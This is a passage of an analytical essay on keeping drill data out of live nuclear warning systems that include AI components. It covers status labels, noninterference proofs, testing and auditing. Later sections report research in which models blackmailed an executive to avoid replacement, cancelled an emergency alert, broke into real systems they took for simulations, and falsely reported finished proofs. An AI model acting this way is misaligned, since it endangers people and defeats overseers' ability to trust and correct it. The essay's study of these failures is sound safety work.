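| Draft | Nothing; it is a template or an unfinished message |

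Real alerts and drills both carry a status label, and the field has no default. The OASIS standard lets a program assume that a message without a language code is in American English, but a message without a status does not conform to the standard. The status values are whole words from a fixed list, so a corrupted letter produces an invalid value rather than a different status. The less obvious values are also useful. NORAD's line checks of June 1980 would have been labelled "System", and a prewritten missile alert could stay a "Draft" until somebody released it.

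The protocol does not guarantee that the reader sees the label. Some devices show only a message's headline, which OASIS suggests keeping to about 160 characters, and the status is not part of the headline. A phone might therefore display an exercise message without the word "exercise". OASIS also intended programs to convert alerts to and from the formats of older equipment, and each conversion has to preserve the status.

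The protocol also does not prevent forgery by itself, because digital signatures are optional. A receiver that cannot check a signature must still process the message and should tell the user that it could not validate the signature. This is sensible for flood warnings, because people could die if an old receiver ignored genuine alerts. In a nuclear warning chain, an unverified message should reach an officer but should not be treated as real.

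### How armed forces mark drill messages

The public rules for military messages mostly require labels on drills but not on real traffic. Under *ACP 121(G)*, an older edition of the allied handbook on military communications, operators prepare and handle exercise messages like any others. To avoid alarming people who are not taking part, the text normally begins with the word "EXERCISE" and the exercise's name, after the security classification and any handling instructions. But this label has the same form as the name of a real operation. In the handbook's examples, only the first word distinguishes the drill "EXERCISE BILL HOOK" from the real "OPERATION MOONSTONE".

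The handbook uses "drill" more narrowly, for messages that train communications staff. Their text must begin and end with the word "DRILL", so someone who receives only half of a message will still see a label. This rule would have helped with the truncated tsunami test of May 2018, but not in Hawaii, where the recording already began and ended with "exercise".

USSTRATCOM had its operators repeat the spoken label before the summary that followed the first launch report and again before any cancellation, so that an officer who joined the call late would hear it at the next stage. The same directive required two separate actions to release a real or simulated warning in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, when seconds matter most, a site's commander could reduce this to one. That saves time but weakens the safeguard when a false report would do the most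 harm. A second press by the same person guards against an accidental release, but not against the operator being mistaken about whether the warning is real.

Military email has a header field that can separate drills from real messages. *Registration of Military Message Handling System (MMHS) Header Fields* (Melnikov and Lunt, 2012) lists four types of message: exercise, operation, project and drill. No type simply means "real", so the field may well be empty in a genuine warning that belongs to no named operation. The receiver must then treat the warning as being of an "undefined type", just as it would a drill message that had lost its label.

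The field also accepts numbers, with 0 for an exercise and 1 for an operation. In common character encodings, the two characters differ by one bit, and many programs store a missing number as 0. A carelessly written program could therefore treat every message without a type as an exercise, even a real warning. An easy fix is to leave 0 unused and give real messages a value of their own.

During an exercise, radio operators mark real messages rather than drill messages. According to *ACP 125(G)*, the allied rules for voice radio, they say "NO PLAY" when an event needs action outside the exercise. Any message without those words sounds like part of the exercise, so a frightened operator who forgets them may not get help. An enemy could also say them. The handbook warns that enemies may imitate friendly stations or replay recordings of earlier traffic, and it requires authentication on insecure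 radio in several situations, such as when a station reports contact with the enemy in plain language. Using "NO PLAY" is not one of them, although a station must always challenge a transmission it suspects.

The challenge procedure gives some idea of how long authentication can take. A station should have about 30 seconds to answer before the challenger tries again, and operators ignore the station after three failures. Three full attempts take about a minute and a half, which is a large part of the warning time for a submarine attack. A correct answer also confirms only who is speaking, so it can't rule out a mistaken message such as NORAD's broadcast of February 1971, which carried the right code word.

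Some drills use the live channel because they are meant to test it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), a "PINNACLE" report tells the Pentagon's command centre about an event of national interest, and a "WHITE PINNACLE" report carries simulated information to check how quickly such reports arrive. Units send both to the same chat room on a secret network and follow each with a telephone call. The target is 15 minutes for the real report and 20 for the simulated one. A single word in the title, "WHITE", distinguishes the two. Only the real report leads to a formal written message within an hour, so news of the simulated event spreads less widely.

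### Rules for AI components

An AI model in the warning chain can lose or misread a label in more ways than a radio operator can. Extrapolating from the rules for message traffic gives four rules for models, but nobody has publicly tried them in a nuclear warning system.

*Simple code outside the model should enforce the label.* A short program can read the label, verify the key, decide where the data may go and stamp the result. Engineers can read every line of such a program, which they can't do with a trained model. The model doesn't need to see the label and should have no means of changing it. If a language model could write to the label field, an attacker who got the sentence "this is part of the exercise" into the text of a real report might cause the model to relabel the report as a drill. The model may still flag data that looks simulated, but only as advice to officers.

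*Every output should inherit the label of its inputs.* This applies to tracks, confidence scores, summaries, translations and notes. When a summary is based on drill data, the program adds "EXERCISE" to the finished text, so the label does not depend on the model including it. On the live side, however, one drill record among 200 real ones should not turn the whole picture into a drill, because a leak could then hide an attack, and an enemy could use this deliberately to hide one. The program should remove drill records before the model combines the data. If it finds one afterwards, it should have the model repeat the work without that record. In the Pave Paws error of March 1980, this rule would have removed the simulated target and kept the real one.

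| Inputs | Label on the output | What it may set off |
|---|---|---|
| All verified as real | Real | Protective steps; people decide on anything irreversible |
| Some unlabelled, contradictory or unverified | Unknown | Protective steps only |
| Some from a drill | Drill, with a second result from the other inputs | Drill actions only; the second result follows its own label |

*Drill and live instances should share no memory.* The drill should run on a separate copy of the model, with its own notes, stored documents and saved results. Engineers can copy live data into it beforehand but should let nothing pass back. Both copies can use the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, because ordinary use does not change them. Retraining does change them, so any unlabelled drill records in the training data become a shared memory that engineers cannot simply delete.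 The drill copy should also lack the passwords and keys for live equipment, so that it cannot send orders to that equipment if it mistakes a drill for an attack.

*Unlabelled data may trigger protective steps but nothing irreversible.* If the odds that an alert is real are 1 to 1,000, a step is worth taking when the harm it would prevent in a real attack is more than 1,000 times the harm it would do in a false alarm. Waking a commander or starting a bomber's engines may qualify. Steps that an adversary can see are riskier, because he may respond to them. A launch can't qualify, since a mistaken launch could do as much harm as the attack it was supposed to answer. AccuWeather's program treated contradictory codes as real, and a program that treated them as a drill would be no better. Keeping "unknown" as a third category lets officers use the first minutes to find out whether the alert is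 real.

Under the last rule, an attacker who stripped the labels from real warnings would limit the defender to protective steps, at least until officers confirmed the attack some other way. That delay matters little to a government whose forces can survive an attack, but one that plans to launch before enemy warheads land may not accept it.

### Cost, realism and drift

Separate systems are expensive. NORAD's test site cost $16 million, although that was at most a fifth of the overrun on its new computers, which the Air Force's inspector general put at $80 to $100 million, according to GAO. A poorer country with one command centre may be unable to afford a second set of machines, but separate keys, a status field and a short program to enforce them cost far less.

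The loss of realism is a more serious objection, since realism is the main reason for drilling on the live system. An armed force could respond by holding most of its drills on separate equipment and a few on the live system. In the opening example, reducing live injections from 1,000 a year to ten cuts false alarms from one a year to one in 100 years. Crews would have less practice at drilling safely on live equipment, so each injection might become riskier. Even if the chance of a leak per injection rose tenfold, there would be one false alarm every ten years. With so few live drills, commanders could also give each one the advance notice, open voice line and second observer that caught the test data on 6 March 1980.

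Separate copies also become less like the live system over time. Requiring every change to be made to the copy first prevents some of these differences. Sending real data to the copy over a one-way link can reveal others, because two identical systems should give the same results from the same input.

The drill copy can go out of date much faster when the system uses AI. If engineers retrain the live model every month and the drill copy every year, crews will spend most of the year practicing with a model that is no longer in use. Updating both from the same file on the same day would fix this, but an error in that file would then reach both copies, so agreement between them would not be evidence that either is correct.

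## How could the separation be checked?

Engineers first have to define exactly what it means for drill data and real data to be separated. They can then prove the separation for some of the software, but they can only test the rest of the system, which includes people, failing hardware and trained AI models.

### Deleting the drill

Computer security already has a definition of this kind of separation, which helps to keep information secret. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if what the first group does "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". In a warning chain, the first group is the drill staff and their machines, and the second is the live crew.

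Let w be everything that enters the system, drill and live, in order. Let p<sub>D</sub>(w) be the same sequence with every drill input deleted, and let out<sub>L</sub>(w) be what the live crew sees after w. In slightly simplified notation, the drill side does not interfere with the live side if, for every possible w,

out<sub>L</sub>(w) = out<sub>L</sub>(p<sub>D</sub>(w)).

Suppose a live feed and a drill feed share a buffer, a small piece of memory where messages wait until the live screen reads them. The live feed reports 3 missiles, and then the drill feed reports 200. Deleting the drill input leaves only the report of 3 missiles.

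| Design of the buffer | Live screen with the drill message | Live screen with it deleted | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot; the screen shows whatever is there | 200 missiles | 3 missiles | No |
| One slot; the screen hides drill messages | Blank | 3 missiles | No |
| Two slots, one for each feed | 3 missiles | 3 missiles | Yes |

In the second design, the drill message overwrites the real one, so the crew misses three missiles. An engineer who tested only for leaks would still approve this design, because it never shows a false attack. Noninterference rules out both leaks and overwriting.

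The two-slot design has passed for one sequence, and the definition requires every sequence. With ten possible messages, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of just 20 messages, far too many to try. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a way round this, called an unwinding theorem, which needs checks only on single steps. Call two states of the machine "alike" if the live side can't tell them apart. The drill side does not interfere if three conditions hold:

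- Alike states give the live side the same outputs.
- The same input turns alike states into alike states.
- A drill input leaves the machine in a state like the one before it.

If every step meets these conditions, an engineer can delete the drill inputs from any sequence one by one without changing what appears on the live side. The one-slot buffer fails the third condition because a drill message changes what the screen will read next.

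Taken strictly, the definition also forbids some useful connections. During the satellite test of 6 March 1980, test lights in NORAD's command post helped the crew recognise the false data. If the drill system switches on such a light, it changes what the live crew sees. Rushby addresses this with a policy that lets one side influence the other only through a named component. His example is an encryption controller, where messages may reach the network only through the encryption device or a bypass for their address headers. A warning chain could likewise let the drill side reach the live crew only through the light. The theorem would not guarantee that the light worked properly, since "it is a separate problem to specify what those components must do".

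### The seL4 proof

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory). Engineers can use it as a separation kernel, which divides one computer into partitions that behave like separate machines. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They proved it for a simpler specification, then relied on an earlier proof that the code does what the specification describes. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years, and theirs took another 51 person-months.

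Trying to prove that the seL4 kernel keeps partitions separate exposed overlooked channels between them, some of which surprised engineers who had worked on the kernel for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition could delete its own reference to learn whether another partition still held one. The team also had to prove that a page of memory passed from one partition to another keeps nothing from its previous user. On a computer that alternated between drills and live work, drill data could be left in such a page.

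The proof holds only if the computer has a single processor, devices cannot write directly to memory, and programs keep checking their devices for new data because the devices cannot interrupt them. The partitions take fixed turns on the processor, so a flood of drill messages can't use up the live side's turns. The live side also can't borrow the drill side's turns during a real attack.

seL4 is not the only system with such a proof. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, describes a simple separation kernel for ARM processors whose designers compared a realistic model with an ideal one that was separate by construction. It also lists a proof of noninterference for a model of a computer architecture called SAFE. A small kernel without a proof can still have serious faults, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX and two other commercial systems. No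 government has said publicly that it relies on a proof of noninterference in its missile warning.

### What the proof leaves out

**Hardware faults.** Goguen and Meseguer excluded fault tolerance. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that the proof's predictions fail if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. A chip that turned zeros into twos, as one apparently did at NORAD in June 1980, would violate the assumption that the hardware works, though the proof would still be valid. The seL4 project has found no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but it has found small defects in everything the proof took for granted, including the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on the assumptions.

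seL4's proofs "explicitly do not address timing channels", according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023). Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that a program that only reads memory still changes what the processor keeps in its fast cache, which changes how long another program has to wait. Security researchers worry that a spy could learn secrets from that wait. In a warning chain the wait itself matters, but a definition of separation that ignores time treats a warning that arrives two minutes late as the same output. Engineers could include the arrival time in the output, but they would then have to prove that drills don't change it. seL4's researchers are still working on proofs about timing, and Sison gave a progress report at their September 2026 summit, according to his research group, Trustworthy Systems (2026).

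Goguen and Meseguer meant their definition to cover manual systems too, so an officer can in principle be a component. But to prove anything about him, an engineer would have to assume that he always follows a known rule. Their definition also leaves out whatever users learn outside the system. In Hawaii in 2018, an officer misunderstood a telephone call and sent a real alert. A proof that the test and live halves of his software were separate would still have held. Such a proof would also hold if a clerk copied a number from a drill screen into a live log.

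An engineer can also prove the wrong property. They might prove that no message labelled as a drill reaches the live screen, but this gives no protection when a drill message has lost its label. The property should instead refer to the line or cryptographic key through which the data entered.

### Cheaper proofs

The main argument against such proofs used to be that they took too much work, but AI has weakened that argument. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because a separate program checks every step.

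The xv6 proof also covers several things that the seL4 team had to assume or forbid, such as start-up code, multiple processors and devices that write directly to memory. It shows that the kernel keeps to its rules, but it does not cover noninterference, which means that one program cannot learn what another is doing. The same methods could probably prove that too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found an error in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that they used, so even a standard account of the hardware needs checking.

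*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes work that extended verification further into the hardware. In five weeks, one researcher directing AI agents produced a chain of verified parts from application code to a processor design, which he sent for manufacture. This leaves less of the hardware unchecked, but a correctly designed chip can still fail in use.

The main remaining danger is that a proof may be sound but establish the wrong property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software with roughly 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand, though that estimate comes from a single comparison. One program put two items in the wrong order when it calculated an encryption key. It passed every proof because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake appeared only when the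 program exchanged an encrypted message with independently written software.

An agent that could not finish one proof told the checker to assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp caught this and forbade it, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places. An auditor of a warning system should therefore ask for a list of every assumption and exclusion, which is much shorter than the proof.

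A defence ministry may be unwilling to send secret code to an AI company's servers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run on local machines. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, on a different selection of theorems.

### Testing what nobody can prove

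A proof of separation only has to show that drill data cannot reach the live copy of a model, because data that never reaches that copy cannot change its answers. It does not have to show how the model responds to every input, which nobody can prove for a large trained model. Tests are still needed for routes the proof does not cover, such as a faulty sensor, a retraining file that contains old drills, or a person.

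#### Paired runs

The simplest test applies the definition of noninterference directly. Engineers start two identical copies of the system in the same state, feed both the same recording of live data, and run a drill on only one. They then compare everything the live screens showed and when. Any difference caused by the drill disproves noninterference, but a match shows only that this drill did not affect the live screens during this recording.

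AI models complicate the comparison because many choose their words partly at random, so two runs might differ even if neither contained a drill. Engineers can fix the random choices in advance or first measure how much runs without a drill differ from each other. The second method needs a lot of data. If a model wrongly reported an attack in one in 10,000 runs without a drill, and a drill doubled that rate, engineers would need about 235,000 runs with a drill and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

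Fixed random choices may not be enough if both copies share a server. Many servers process requests in groups, and a group's size can slightly change how calculations are rounded. A drill could then change a live answer without any drill data reaching the live model. A paired run can reveal this only if engineers run it on shared hardware like that in the real system.

#### Damaged labels

A second kind of test deliberately damages the labels. Most of the faults worth testing have already happened somewhere, and the rules in the previous section give the right response to each.

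| Fault to introduce | Earlier case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Message breaks off before its label | Alaska tsunami test, May 2018 | Show as unknown |
| Test flag with the number of a real event | AccuWeather's tsunami alert, February 2018 | Show as unknown |
| "This is not a drill" inside a labelled drill | Hawaii, January 2018 | Keep the drill label and alert the supervisor |
| Simulated target matched to a real one | Pave Paws radar, March 1980 | Remove the simulated target and keep the real one |
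| Real report with a forged drill label | No known case | Show as unknown, because the key does not verify |

The last fault tests whether the system would miss a real attack, a risk engineers may neglect if they think only about false alarms. Engineers should run these tests on a separate copy of the system, because a drill message without a label is what causes drill data to leak into the live system.

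#### Markers

Engineers can also plant a harmless marker in each drill, using something that could not occur in real data, such as a track with an impossible serial number or a nonsense phrase in a written report. Afterwards they search the live logs, summaries, AI notes and training files for it. Finding the marker there shows that drill data has leaked and, if every drill has its own marker, which drill it came from.

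Not finding the marker is weaker evidence than finding it, because a fusion program may average the marker away, or a summary may omit it, even though other drill data gets through. Live software should never discard data because it contains a marker, since an enemy who learned the marker could use it to hide an attack.

#### Replays

The failures at NORAD make good tests because investigators know what the officers saw. To replay the November 1979 failure, engineers would show a mass attack on the main display of a copy of the warning system while its satellite and radar data showed no missiles. The software should report the contradiction within a set time. To replay the June 1980 failure, they would randomly replace zeros with twos in the outgoing messages and check that each command post rejected the altered messages. NORAD effectively ran this second test on 6 June 1980, but SAC was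 still connected, and bomber crews started their engines again.

A language model's training data probably includes accounts of both alarms, so the model might pass the test by recognising the story. Engineers should therefore change the dates, places and numbers. Even then, a pass would not show that the model would behave the same way in a real attack.

### How many clean drills are enough?

Suppose each drill has the same chance p of a leak, independently of the others. The chance that n drills are all clean is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that gives a clean record a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

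| Clean drills in a row | 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

A thousand clean drills are therefore consistent with a system that leaks once in every 350 drills. At 1,000 drills a year, it would take 3,000 years of clean drills to bound the leak rate at one in a million. An automatic test every ten seconds on a separate copy would reach that bound in just under a year, but the result would apply only to the copy. A single leak would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so engineers would then need 4.7 million trials to reach one in a million.

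These numbers are optimistic in practice. A thousand replays of one scenario with the same settings are closer to one trial than to a thousand. A major software change or a retrained model also restarts the count, so a model retrained every month can never build up a long record.

Testing safeguards one at a time takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but it provides no evidence that they fail independently. If three safeguards each pass 300 trials, each probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If they also fail independently, all three will fail together less than about once in a million trials. The separate tests take 900 trials in total, whereas showing directly that the three fail together this rarely would take about three million.

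### A failure nobody can repeat

The formula also assumes that the tests recreate the conditions of real use, so tests without a failure support a bound only for conditions like those tested. After November 1979, NORAD's investigators tested for four months and could not reproduce the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the false alarm required a backup computer to take over at a particular moment during a software test. If the investigators never switched computers at that moment, the failure could not have appeared, however many trials they ran.

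It also can't show that a repair has worked, because if the failure appears neither before nor after the repair, the two results are the same.

NORAD's separate test site was a good response because it removed the path from test software to live displays, whatever had gone wrong on that path. Good records also help. If the system saves every input, switch setting and software version, investigators can rerun the minutes before a failure exactly. For an AI component, investigators would also need the model's weights, stored notes and random choices.

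### Who could check?

An internal review board can examine almost everything, but it works for the organisation it is investigating. Hartinger, who ran NORAD, wrote in a letter that in January 1980, before the board had finished its tests, his staff briefed the Air Force chief of staff and other Pentagon officials on the November alarm. Nothing in his letter suggests that the board hid anything, but nobody outside the military had checked its work.

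Legislative auditors are more independent. Much of the public record of the 1980 alarms comes from the Senate report by Hart and Goldwater and from GAO, the US Congress's auditor. An auditor today would first need an inventory of the system's components. American nuclear command has more than 200 of them, and simple forms of AI already run in areas including early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would give auditors much more to examine.

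A formal proof would make part of the auditor's job easier. Murray and colleagues point out that anyone can run their proof through small, independently written checking programs, so an auditor would not have to trust the contractor. seL4's code is public, so the main thing a military user would need to keep secret is the configuration, which specifies which parts of the system may send data to which others. A few cleared specialists could review that.

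Allies have a direct interest in checking the separation, since NORAD's computers sent the false warning of November 1979 to Canada and Britain too. They could search their own logs for drill markers without seeing any American code. That would detect drill data that had reached them, but not drill data that had appeared only on American screens.

A rival has the most to fear from a false alarm but the least access to the warning system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones that looked the same. They argue that AI has no comparable test, because methods for examining a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts. Even if such a test existed, a rival could not be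 sure that the software it inspected would still be in use the next day. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, adds that AI in command systems is hard to monitor with the kinds of inspections used in earlier treaties. Fujimoto and Benz suggest confidence-building measures, which aim for openness and cooperation without requiring limits or reductions.

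### From a promise to a test

Several nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, but this commitment is hard to check without an agreed definition of human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) attributes slow progress on norms and standards to the lack of such a definition.

Two features in the November 2026 issue of Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, address the problem. *AI and Nuclear Command* argues that states need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. The other, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, shares its subject and most of its title with a joint project of the Association, the European Leadership Network and a research group at Berkeley. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*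 describes the project's plan to draw up a menu of specific policies and try them out in tabletop exercises, where experts talk through an imaginary crisis.

Such exercises can show whether officials understand a safeguard and would accept it, but not whether the software works. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls them "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation captures all of nuclear command in a real crisis.

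Noninterference offers one way to make part of the promise precise. The system must never issue a launch order if every human authorisation is removed from its inputs, whatever the other inputs are. This is a channel-control policy, like the one for Rushby's encryption controller, because it allows AI to influence a launch only through a person. Engineers could prove that suitable software satisfies the policy and test for it in other software. A false warning could still convince a president to authorise a launch, since the policy requires only that a person act.

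### What secrecy rules out

Governments will not publish the configuration of a warning network, its markers or its keys. They also have good reason to keep the results of damaged-label tests secret, since an enemy could use a list of the faults that got through to fake an attack or hide one. For the same reasons, they are unlikely ever to let a rival run its own tests on a live system.

A government could publish some useful facts that are much less sensitive, including the exact property it has proved, the assumptions behind the proof, the number of drills it ran in a year, the number of leaks and how long officers took to spot them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each year's software and test records, so that cleared auditors could later confirm that nobody had altered them. Outsiders would still have to trust the government's numbers, but an official who published false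 ones would risk exposure by an auditor or an ally. Hart and Goldwater published similar numbers in October 1980, during the Cold War, showing how often NORAD's warnings had led to each type of conference.

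## Can a drill show how an AI would behave in a real attack?

An armed force that put an AI model into its warning chain would want to know how the model would respond to a mass missile attack. It could find out only from drills and tests, which leads to a dilemma:

1. No country has ever detected a mass nuclear attack, so engineers can observe a model's response only to simulated ones.
2. Either the model can tell a simulated attack from a real one, or it cannot.
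3. If it can, it may respond differently to the two, and its record in drills may not predict what it would do in an attack.
4. If it cannot, it will treat drill data that leaks into the live system as a real attack.
5. Engineers therefore have either a drill record they can't rely on or a model that a leak will fool.

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. This ability is a matter of degree, so the same model can behave differently in drills and real attacks and also mistake a leaked drill for an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises nine drills in ten and mistakes one real attack in ten for a drill. It makes no serious errors when it classifies an event as a drill, but makes one in every ten events it classifies as real. Engineers would see serious errors in 1 per cent of drills, but the model would make them in 9 per cent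 of real attacks. It would also treat one leaked drill in ten as real.

Better reasoning would not necessarily help. In the earlier example, simulated attacks are a million times as common as real ones, so a clue that appeared 1,000 times as often in real attacks as in simulated ones would still leave the odds at 1,000 to one in favour of a drill. A model that reasoned correctly from those odds would dismiss a real attack as a drill.

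The dilemma has two gaps. First, a model might recognise a drill and still respond exactly as it would to an attack, which experiments would have to test. Second, a leak can fool the model without misleading the rest of the warning chain, if an officer or a program outside the model stops the data.

### Crews in announced and unannounced drills

Armed forces already face this dilemma with people. On 6 March 1980, NORAD's staff had three days' notice of a satellite test and recognised the stray test data at once. Their response is little evidence of how they would have handled a surprise. Crews in an unannounced drill respond more as they would in an attack, which also makes such drills dangerous. During such drills, an officer in Hawaii sent the public a real alert in 2018, and a missile crew on the USS Saratoga fired live missiles in 1992. Other things also went wrong in both cases, so comparing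 them with the NORAD test does not isolate the effect of giving notice.

Running a drill without warning also does not guarantee that participants will believe it is real. When the hijack call came on 11 September 2001, the sergeant who took it first asked whether it was an exercise. An officer who has been through hundreds of drills can suspect another one even when the script has no flaws.

A crew that has had one surprise drill will expect the next, but engineers can surprise an AI model thousands of times if they clear its notes between runs. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, which they can't do with a human crew. But copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas the officer's colleagues in Hawaii did not make his.

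### How well do models recognise tests?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 test and real-use transcripts from 61 sources. The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

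Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores 0.89 and mistakes one real conversation in ten for a test will catch about two-thirds of the tests, which is far from reliable but enough to distort a drill record.

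*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of the models' internal calculations separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to tell them apart grows with a model's size along a regular curve.

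Some of this apparent skill may be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings for real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies. Every model they tested rated conversations with one Claude model as the most genuine. A warning model might likewise learn the patterns of one simulator and fail to recognise drills from another.

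The scores also come from asking a model directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly, but they did not test its honesty. The transcripts contained conversations and programming work, not missile tracks.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with its model Claude Opus 4. In the fictional scenario, a company executive was about to replace the model, which had information about his affair that it could use to blackmail him. The researchers told the model that it was either in a test or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs, it called the situation a test 64.8 per cent of the time and real 21.4 per cent of the time, and gave no clear answer in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and in 6.5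 per cent of those it called a test.

On those figures, a record drawn only from runs the model recognised as tests would understate the misbehaviour more than eightfold. But the model itself labelled each run as a test or real, so whatever led it to write "real" may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

Another of Anthropic's scenarios is closer to a warning chain. The executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services, an option intended for drills and false alarms. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs when the executive planned to replace them and opposed their goals. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 hardly ever did. Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely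 contrived", and the rates are a poor guide to how models would behave in real use. But the scenario illustrates why a model should not have the authority to declare an alarm a drill.

Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested have given mixed results. Some edit the model's written reasoning to add or remove a remark that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that such edits changed how often a model acted covertly in a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, but had at most small effects on the answers of several open models in a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal signals instead, the size and direction of the change in behaviour varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a possible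 explanation from Nayan and colleagues, that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Its internal signals were largely enough to distinguish tests from real use, but this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

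Most of a model's suspicions that it is being tested do not appear in what it writes. In April 2026 Anthropic measured unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that the signals clearly pointed to awareness in 6.8 per cent of the turns examined, and that the model wrote nothing about it in about 19 out of 20 of those turns. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

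### Real systems taken for a simulation

In 2026, models also made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and the model had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. Three models broke into three real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January.

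In July, Anthropic's explanation was that the models had believed the label, arguably with good reason. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence:

- **Claude Mythos 5** wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers gave it clearer signs that the systems were real, it admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on. Only unambiguous proof stopped it.
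- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut its rate of engaging with the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.
- **An unreleased research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it kept going.

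Anthropic now calls the first model's reasoning biased, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from the incidents.

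When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the situation was real. Engineers therefore can't adjust drill results by assuming that a model will always behave worse, or always better, in real life.

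Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. A model trained to recognise mass attacks would have been trained only on simulated ones. Mythos 5 also treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were staged. A real attack would likewise come after a warning model's training had ended, and would not resemble any real event in its records.

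### Simulated nuclear crises

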